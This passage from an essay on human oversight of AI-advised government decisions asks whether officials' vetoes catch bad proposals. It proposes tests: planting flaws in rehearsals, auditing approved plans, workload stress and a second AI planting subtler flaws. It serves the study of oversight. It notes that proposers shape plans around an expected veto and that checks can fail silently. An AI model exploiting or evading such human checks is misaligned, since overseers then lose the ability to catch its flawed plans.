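Suppose two officials each review 10,000 proposals. The first has a good adviser that makes 100 bad proposals, and she refuses 95 of them and no good ones. The second has a poor adviser that makes 1,000 bad proposals, and he refuses 50 of them and 45 good ones. Both refuse 95 proposals, just under 1 per cent, but she approves five bad ones and he approves 950.

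A veto can also work without being used, because a proposer that expects a refusal will change the plan first. In the budget example based on Romer and Rosenthal's model, the chooser never refuses, but her veto still keeps spending at 78 when the proposer wants more. To test whether her veto has this effect, officials could tell the system in rehearsals that she will accept no guarantee above a certain size, then vary that size and see whether the plans change.

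To tell a good adviser from an empty veto, the ministry would need records that most organisations don't keep:

| Record | If the adviser is good and the veto works | If the veto is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws planted in rehearsals | Officials refuse most of these plans | Officials sign most of them |
| Independent checks on a random sample of approved plans | Few serious flaws | Many |
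| The official's own choice, written down before she sees the recommendation | She sometimes keeps it, and is often right to | She nearly always drops it |
| Share of planted flaws caught when the workload doubles | About the same | Much lower |
| A week without the system | Staff produce usable plans | They can't |

Checking a sample of the approved plans matters most, because a record of refusals doesn't show which bad plans were approved. The software company in He and colleagues' study had no such sample, so its flat figures can be interpreted in two opposite ways. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes auditing whether people still understand the work they are responsible for, which would provide some of the missing evidence.

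Planting flaws in plans takes fewer resources and gives a quick answer when the difference in detection rates is large. An official who catches 95 per cent of serious flaws would find at least three out of five more than 99 times in 100, while one who catches 5 per cent would do so less than once in 800. Officials must not be able to tell a test from a real decision, and someone must remove the flaws before anyone acts on the plans.

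People can only plant flaws they can think of, and a far more capable system may make others. A second AI system could plant subtler flaws and make them harder to spot each time. At some point the officials would start to miss them, and the ministry would then know roughly how difficult a plan has to be before its veto stops working. It could learn this long before a large bank fails, while it still has analysts to retrain and time to insist on simpler plans.
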